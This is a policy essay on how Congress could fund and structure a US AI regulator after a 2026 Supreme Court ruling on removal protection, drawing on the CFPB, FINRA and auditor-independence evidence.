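Vought was carrying out the wishes of a President who could have dismissed him at any time. Until 2026, someone designing a new regulator could try to avoid the result in *Seila Law* by putting a multi-member commission in charge. In 1935 the Supreme Court had upheld removal protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, and Congress had used the same model for many other agencies.

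On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* to end removal protection for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The case arose from Trump's dismissal of Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted 5–4 to keep the protection for the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss Fed governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denied, about her mortgage applications.

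After *Slaughter*, standing funding can make an agency more dependent on the President. An agency that needs a yearly budget has to satisfy both the President and Congress. Without that yearly vote, Congress loses much of its routine influence, while the President keeps all of his. He can tell the agency's head how much to request and which cases to bring. Alito warned about this in his 2024 dissent.

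The CFPB's statute also makes it unusually easy for a President to shrink the agency. When Congress gives an agency a fixed sum, a 1974 law generally requires the executive to spend the money or ask Congress to cancel it. Presidents have contested the extent of that duty, but it gives an agency's defenders a definite amount to sue over. The CFPB's statute sets only a maximum and lets the director decide how much the agency needs within it. In 2024 that discretion looked like a source of independence because people were thinking about pressure from Congress.

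The Senate's power to confirm directors has done little to secure the Bureau's funding, because Vought and Paoletta both ran the Bureau as acting directors, without Senate confirmation for that job.

### Could an AI regulator claim the Federal Reserve's exception?

A US AI regulator probably could not be independent of the President if it had the powers people usually want a regulator to have. An agency that licensed, investigated and fined AI developers would be exercising executive power, and *Slaughter* covers agencies that do. Its defenders could argue that AI, like monetary policy, needs expert decisions made with a long view, and that a President might be tempted to relax safety rules before an election. That is a reasonable argument for independence, but supporters of other regulators can make much the same argument about their fields.

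The Federal Reserve also has a history that a new agency would lack. In an emergency order in May 2025, the Court called it a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" that follows in the tradition of the first two national banks, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816. Even with that history, it kept its protection by a single vote.

Congress could not solve the problem by placing an AI regulator inside the Federal Reserve, either. Dodd-Frank established the CFPB as an independent bureau "in the Federal Reserve System," but its director still lost removal protection.

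A body that only tested AI systems and published the results would have a better chance, because it might not exercise any executive power. It would also have much less power over the companies. Even the power to require them to submit their systems for testing would weaken its claim.

### The case for presidential control

Many people think a President should have this control, because regulation is partly political. If a regulator's head can't be dismissed and the agency never has to ask for money, voters can elect a new President and a new Congress and still have the same regulator making decisions they dislike. On this view, *Slaughter* restored accountability, and the Bureau's smaller budget reflected the result of the 2024 election. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Bureau's funding requests have risen and fallen with its leadership since the beginning, so Vought's cuts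 were an extreme case of an existing pattern.

The argument is especially strong for AI. Nobody knows yet which rules will work. If an agency made a serious mistake early on, by regulating too much or too little, someone would need the authority to correct it, and a President can do that faster than Congress.

But elected officials also passed the statutes that created the Bureau and gave it duties, and those statutes remain in force until Congress changes them. A President who wins an election may fairly choose a director who brings fewer cases and runs a leaner office, but closing the agency is different. In 2025 Congress cut the Bureau's funding cap by almost half but kept the Bureau, and a few months later Vought was trying to leave it with no money. Democratic accountability supports Congress's decision much better than it supports Vought's attempt.

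## Four ways to pay for an AI regulator

Congress could pay for an AI regulator with a yearly budget, a standing draw on public money like the CFPB's, or assessments on AI developers. It could also leave the job to a private body that collects dues from the companies it regulates. Lawyers writing about the 2026 proposals don't apply the 2024 funding ruling to them. *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) mentions the CFPB only for the ruling on its director, and *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) doesn't mention the agency. Any view of how the Appropriations Clause would apply to these designs is therefore an inference from the Court's opinion.

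### Annual appropriations

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, and authorize $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). Congress has not formally authorized the center, FedScoop reports, and the Commerce Secretary renamed it in 2025 on his own authority.

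An authorization only allows Congress to appropriate the money later. The appropriations committees could then provide the full $100 million, half of it or nothing. This is the ordinary way to fund an agency and raises no constitutional question, but it gives Congress the most control.

The sum is also small for the job. Thomas suggests that a very good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so $100 million would hire a hundred of them and leave nothing for computing. The draft would let the center pay experts more than the usual federal rates, though probably not that much more. Roll Call adds that the center could keep the fees it charged to license outside auditors, but that its powers would end three years after the bill became law. A company that opposed the center could wait and lobby against renewal.

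Obernolte followed the draft in July with a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write safety rules, license auditors and review reports of serious incidents. The bill authorizes no money for this work. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. Money for everything else would have to come from what Congress gives the Commerce Department each year.

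A much stronger proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator "is up and running" and has set clear rules. Unless its statute provided otherwise, the regulator would depend on annual appropriations, like most agencies. At first, AI companies would have a reason to lobby for its funding, because a refusal by Congress to fund it would prolong the pause. Once the regulator had opened and approved some models, the companies would have the usual reasons to want it underfunded.

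Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that the National Institute of Standards and Technology set safety standards and that government and outside testers check models against them. Her framework has no legislative text yet, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The institute already depends on a yearly budget.

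Companies can try to use that yearly vote against their regulator, as Fannie Mae did. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders, and Congress set up their former regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight, in 1992. The two firms funded the office through assessments, at no cost to taxpayers, but it could spend the money only after Congress approved its budget each year. In 2004 the office was investigating Fannie Mae's accounts. Its 2006 report found that Fannie Mae's managers had told their lobbyists to get language into an appropriations bill that would cut the office's money until its director was replaced.

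The office was describing an opponent, so its account deserves some caution, but Congress seems to have accepted that there was a problem. In 2008 it replaced the office with a new agency whose assessments need no yearly approval. AI developers would have the same opportunity under either of Obernolte's texts, and the President would also control the head of the office they deal with.

### A capped draw on public money

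An AI regulator funded like the CFPB would also be well protected from a constitutional challenge to its funding, since the Court has approved that arrangement under its source-and-purpose test. Congress would have less control over the regulator, and the companies would have no annual funding bill to lobby on. The CFPB's troubles since 2024 came from weaknesses that careful drafting could partly fix.

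Most urgently, the transfer should be automatic. The CFPB's director has to request money, so an acting director could stop requesting it. A statute could instead order the Treasury to credit a set amount to the regulator on the first day of each quarter, without a request. It could also require the regulator to spend what its listed duties need, because a hostile director could otherwise leave the money unspent.

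The statute should also define its funding source clearly enough that an accounting dispute can't cut off the money. If Congress used the Federal Reserve again, it could write "gross receipts, before any deduction for expenses" where the CFPB's law has "combined earnings." Naming the Treasury's general fund, as many standing appropriations do, would be simpler. The Federal Reserve has no particular connection with AI, and money from the general fund wouldn't depend on "earnings" that can run out when interest rates rise.

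The cap is harder to get right. The CFPB's cap rises with the wages of state and local government workers, which is reasonable for an agency that mostly employs lawyers and examiners. An AI regulator would also need computing power and very expensive engineers, and the models it tested would keep getting larger. Suppose Congress set a cap of $500 million and raised it by 3% a year, while the cost of proper testing started at the same $500 million and grew by 30% a year. After five years:

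Cap: $500 million × 1.03⁵ ≈ $580 million

Testing costs: $500 million × 1.30⁵ ≈ $1.86 billion

The regulator could then afford less than a third of the work, although nobody had cut its budget. These growth rates are invented, and testing might get cheaper as AI systems take over more of it. But any budget indexed to general prices or wages will fall behind if testing costs grow much faster than either.

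Congress could tie the cap to testing costs by having an outside auditor estimate each year what the required tests would cost. Or it could use developers' spending as a proxy. The FRONTIER Act already defines "AI-related development expenditures," which include spending on training, security and evaluation, to decide which developers its rules cover. A cap of 0.5% of that spending would be $500 million if the covered developers spent a total of $100 billion, and it would rise as they spent more. The companies would supply the spending figures, so the regulator would need the power to audit them. A slump in investment would also lower the cap while existing models stayed in use, but a fixed minimum would limit the drop.

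A later Congress can change the funding formula however the statute is worded, as the 2025 cut to the CFPB showed. And since *Slaughter*, the President can dismiss the head of a regulator with enforcement powers, even if the statute protects the agency's funding. The remedies would make it harder to deprive the agency of money without attracting notice, but they wouldn't make its head bring a case that the President didn't want.

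### Assessments on developers

Bank regulators mostly fund themselves by charging the banks. An AI regulator could do the same with a very small change to the FRONTIER Act. The Act's fee clause covers the expenses of administering "this subsection," which Congress could change to "this Act." Congress would also have to let the regulator spend the fees without a further vote. Otherwise, either the fees would go to the Treasury and the regulator would again need an appropriation, or the regulator would be like the Fannie Mae office, with industry money that only Congress could release.

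The Appropriations Clause is unlikely to be the obstacle, given what Justice Thomas wrote about customs fees. A challenger would do better to argue that Congress had handed its taxing power to an agency. The Supreme Court considered that argument in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications companies to subsidize service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The statute set no rate or maximum but said the funding should be "sufficient" for the purpose.

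Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, refused to require the numerical limit the challengers wanted. She reasoned that "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling, because the agency may raise neither less nor more than the programs need. A numerical limit might restrain an agency less, since Congress could set it absurdly high. The statute also described whom the subsidies were for and what kinds of services they should cover, which gave courts a standard for judging the levy.

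The challengers also objected to a private company calculating how much money the FCC's programs will need. The Court answered that the company only advises the FCC, which makes the decision.

An AI levy "sufficient" to pay for a listed set of tests would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but a levy to "promote AI safety," in whatever amount the agency chose, would be much more vulnerable. The drafter should add a cap anyway, because Gorsuch, Alito and Thomas dissented in 2025. Thomas had written the CFPB opinion, but his generous view of appropriations evidently doesn't extend to open-ended levies.

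The other risk is that the regulator comes to depend on a few large payers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which regulated savings banks, got its money from assessments on them, and Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue between 2003 and 2008. A Senate subcommittee found in 2011 that the office's examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, while its managers took little formal action. The office's director once called Washington Mutual his "largest constituent." The bank's collapse in September 2008 was the largest bank failure in US history, and Congress later abolished the office.

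Far fewer companies would fund an AI regulator. If the six companies that signed the White House's 2026 accord on AI safety paid equal shares, each would supply about 17% of the funding, more than Washington Mutual did. If they paid in proportion to their spending on AI, the biggest spender would supply even more.

But Washington Mutual could have changed its charter and moved to another regulator, taking its fees with it. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. This competition among regulators for fee-payers probably mattered more than the percentage. A developer facing a single national AI regulator couldn't switch regulators, but it could threaten to slow its investment in the United States, and a President might listen.

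Thomas would spread the burden by charging the companies that sell computing power, who would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. He proposes this for a private regulator, but it would work for a public one. His statute would set a minimum and a maximum charge, each as a percentage of spending on computing. The minimum would be especially useful given the CFPB's experience, because it would stop a hostile agency head from setting the charge at almost nothing. But the burden may be spread less widely than he expects, because a few firms sell most of the computing power and some of them, such as Google, also develop frontier models.

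### An industry-funded self-regulatory organization

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers. Every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to join, and FINRA can fine its members or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

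That April article proposed the same arrangement for AI, and by July the idea had more powerful backers. Google published a version in June. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) explains that, under Google's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous capabilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later a condition of selling in the United States. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, with the SEC as supervisor.

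None of this has become law. The administration's draft executive order for a self-regulatory organization circulated but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that on September 29 the White House announced its accord with AI companies instead of a regulator, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies. The six signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

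The Appropriations Clause may not apply to a body funded by its members' dues. The Clause restricts money "drawn from the Treasury," and dues would go from one private account to another. In its 2024 ruling, the Court didn't decide whether dues that a federal law makes compulsory count as public money. If a court held that they did, a statute naming the dues as the source and the body's regulatory work as the purpose would probably satisfy the Court's test. A drafter should therefore name both as a precaution.

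Congress could do little to control the dues except change the law. The President would have more control than the word "private" suggests. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency approve the organization's budget. Some federal official almost certainly has to approve it, since the Court upheld the FCC's arrangement partly because the private company there only gave advice. That official would answer to the President. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, makes the same complaint about the Treasury's plan, which by September had the organization reporting to a Treasury official.

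The companies would have the most influence of all. FINRA has more than 3,000 members, while an AI body might have a dozen. Thomas would give independent governors a majority on the board and let the supervisor impose its own rule if the organization failed to act. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute essay on the lessons of financial crises, accepts such bodies only as one part of AI regulation.

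### Independence from the President and the Appointments Clause

Thomas values the board mainly because the President couldn't dismiss its members. Wilf-Townsend makes a broader argument for third-party regulators, a term that includes licensed auditors as well as self-regulatory organizations. He thinks they can pay scarce technical experts more than the government does and adapt faster to new problems. He also thinks the events of 2026 strengthened the case for political insulation. In June the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, three days after the company launched them, and Anthropic had to withdraw them entirely. Anthropic says the order didn't detail the security concern. Wilf-Townsend argues that an outside auditor with a long contract could at least give the public a second expert opinion, and that nobody could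 summarily fire its leaders.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, replies that this kind of independence is unconstitutional. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group that made the same argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint principal federal officers with the Senate's consent, and lets Congress allow the President alone, the courts or department heads to appoint lesser officers. FINRA's staff examine firms and enforce federal securities law, which Morgan regards as executive power, but nobody appointed them in any of these ways. Morgan argues that an AI version would have the same defect.

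FINRA has operated for years despite such objections, so Morgan's view is not the law today, but it is still a serious risk. In 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably can't expel a firm before the SEC can review the expulsion. A new AI body might also be easier to challenge in court than FINRA, depending on how Congress set it up. For example, Thomas suggests that the statute could name the first independent board members. If a court decided that those members were federal officers, Congress would have no power to choose them.

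Wilf-Townsend's auditors are safer on this point than Thomas's board, as long as they only test and report, and leave orders and fines to a federal agency. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government must keep final control. The drawback is that the President would then control all enforcement, so the auditors' independence would protect their findings but not the government's response to them.

### Who pays the auditors

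It also matters whether the auditors are independent of the companies. Wilf-Townsend cites an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on 473 plants and published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. About half the plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool and had engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

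Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

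The FRONTIER Act would mostly follow the old Gujarat system. Developers would choose and pay their auditors, although payment for the yearly compliance audit couldn't depend on the result. The Under Secretary could demand a fresh assessment to check an earlier one, which resembles the repeated measurements. But the bill would also protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, which would remove one of their reasons to be careful. Companies also hire their own auditors under the White House accord.

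Congress could copy the Gujarat reform by collecting an assessment from all large developers, pooling the money and letting the regulator assign the auditors. Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money away from whoever defines what "safe" means, but let it pay for shared testing tools. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the bond issuers who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They also warn that the science of testing frontier models is not settled. An AI auditor's work would be harder to check than an audit in Gujarat, where an engineer could return to a chimney and measure the smoke again, so the same payment system would probably achieve less at first than it did there.
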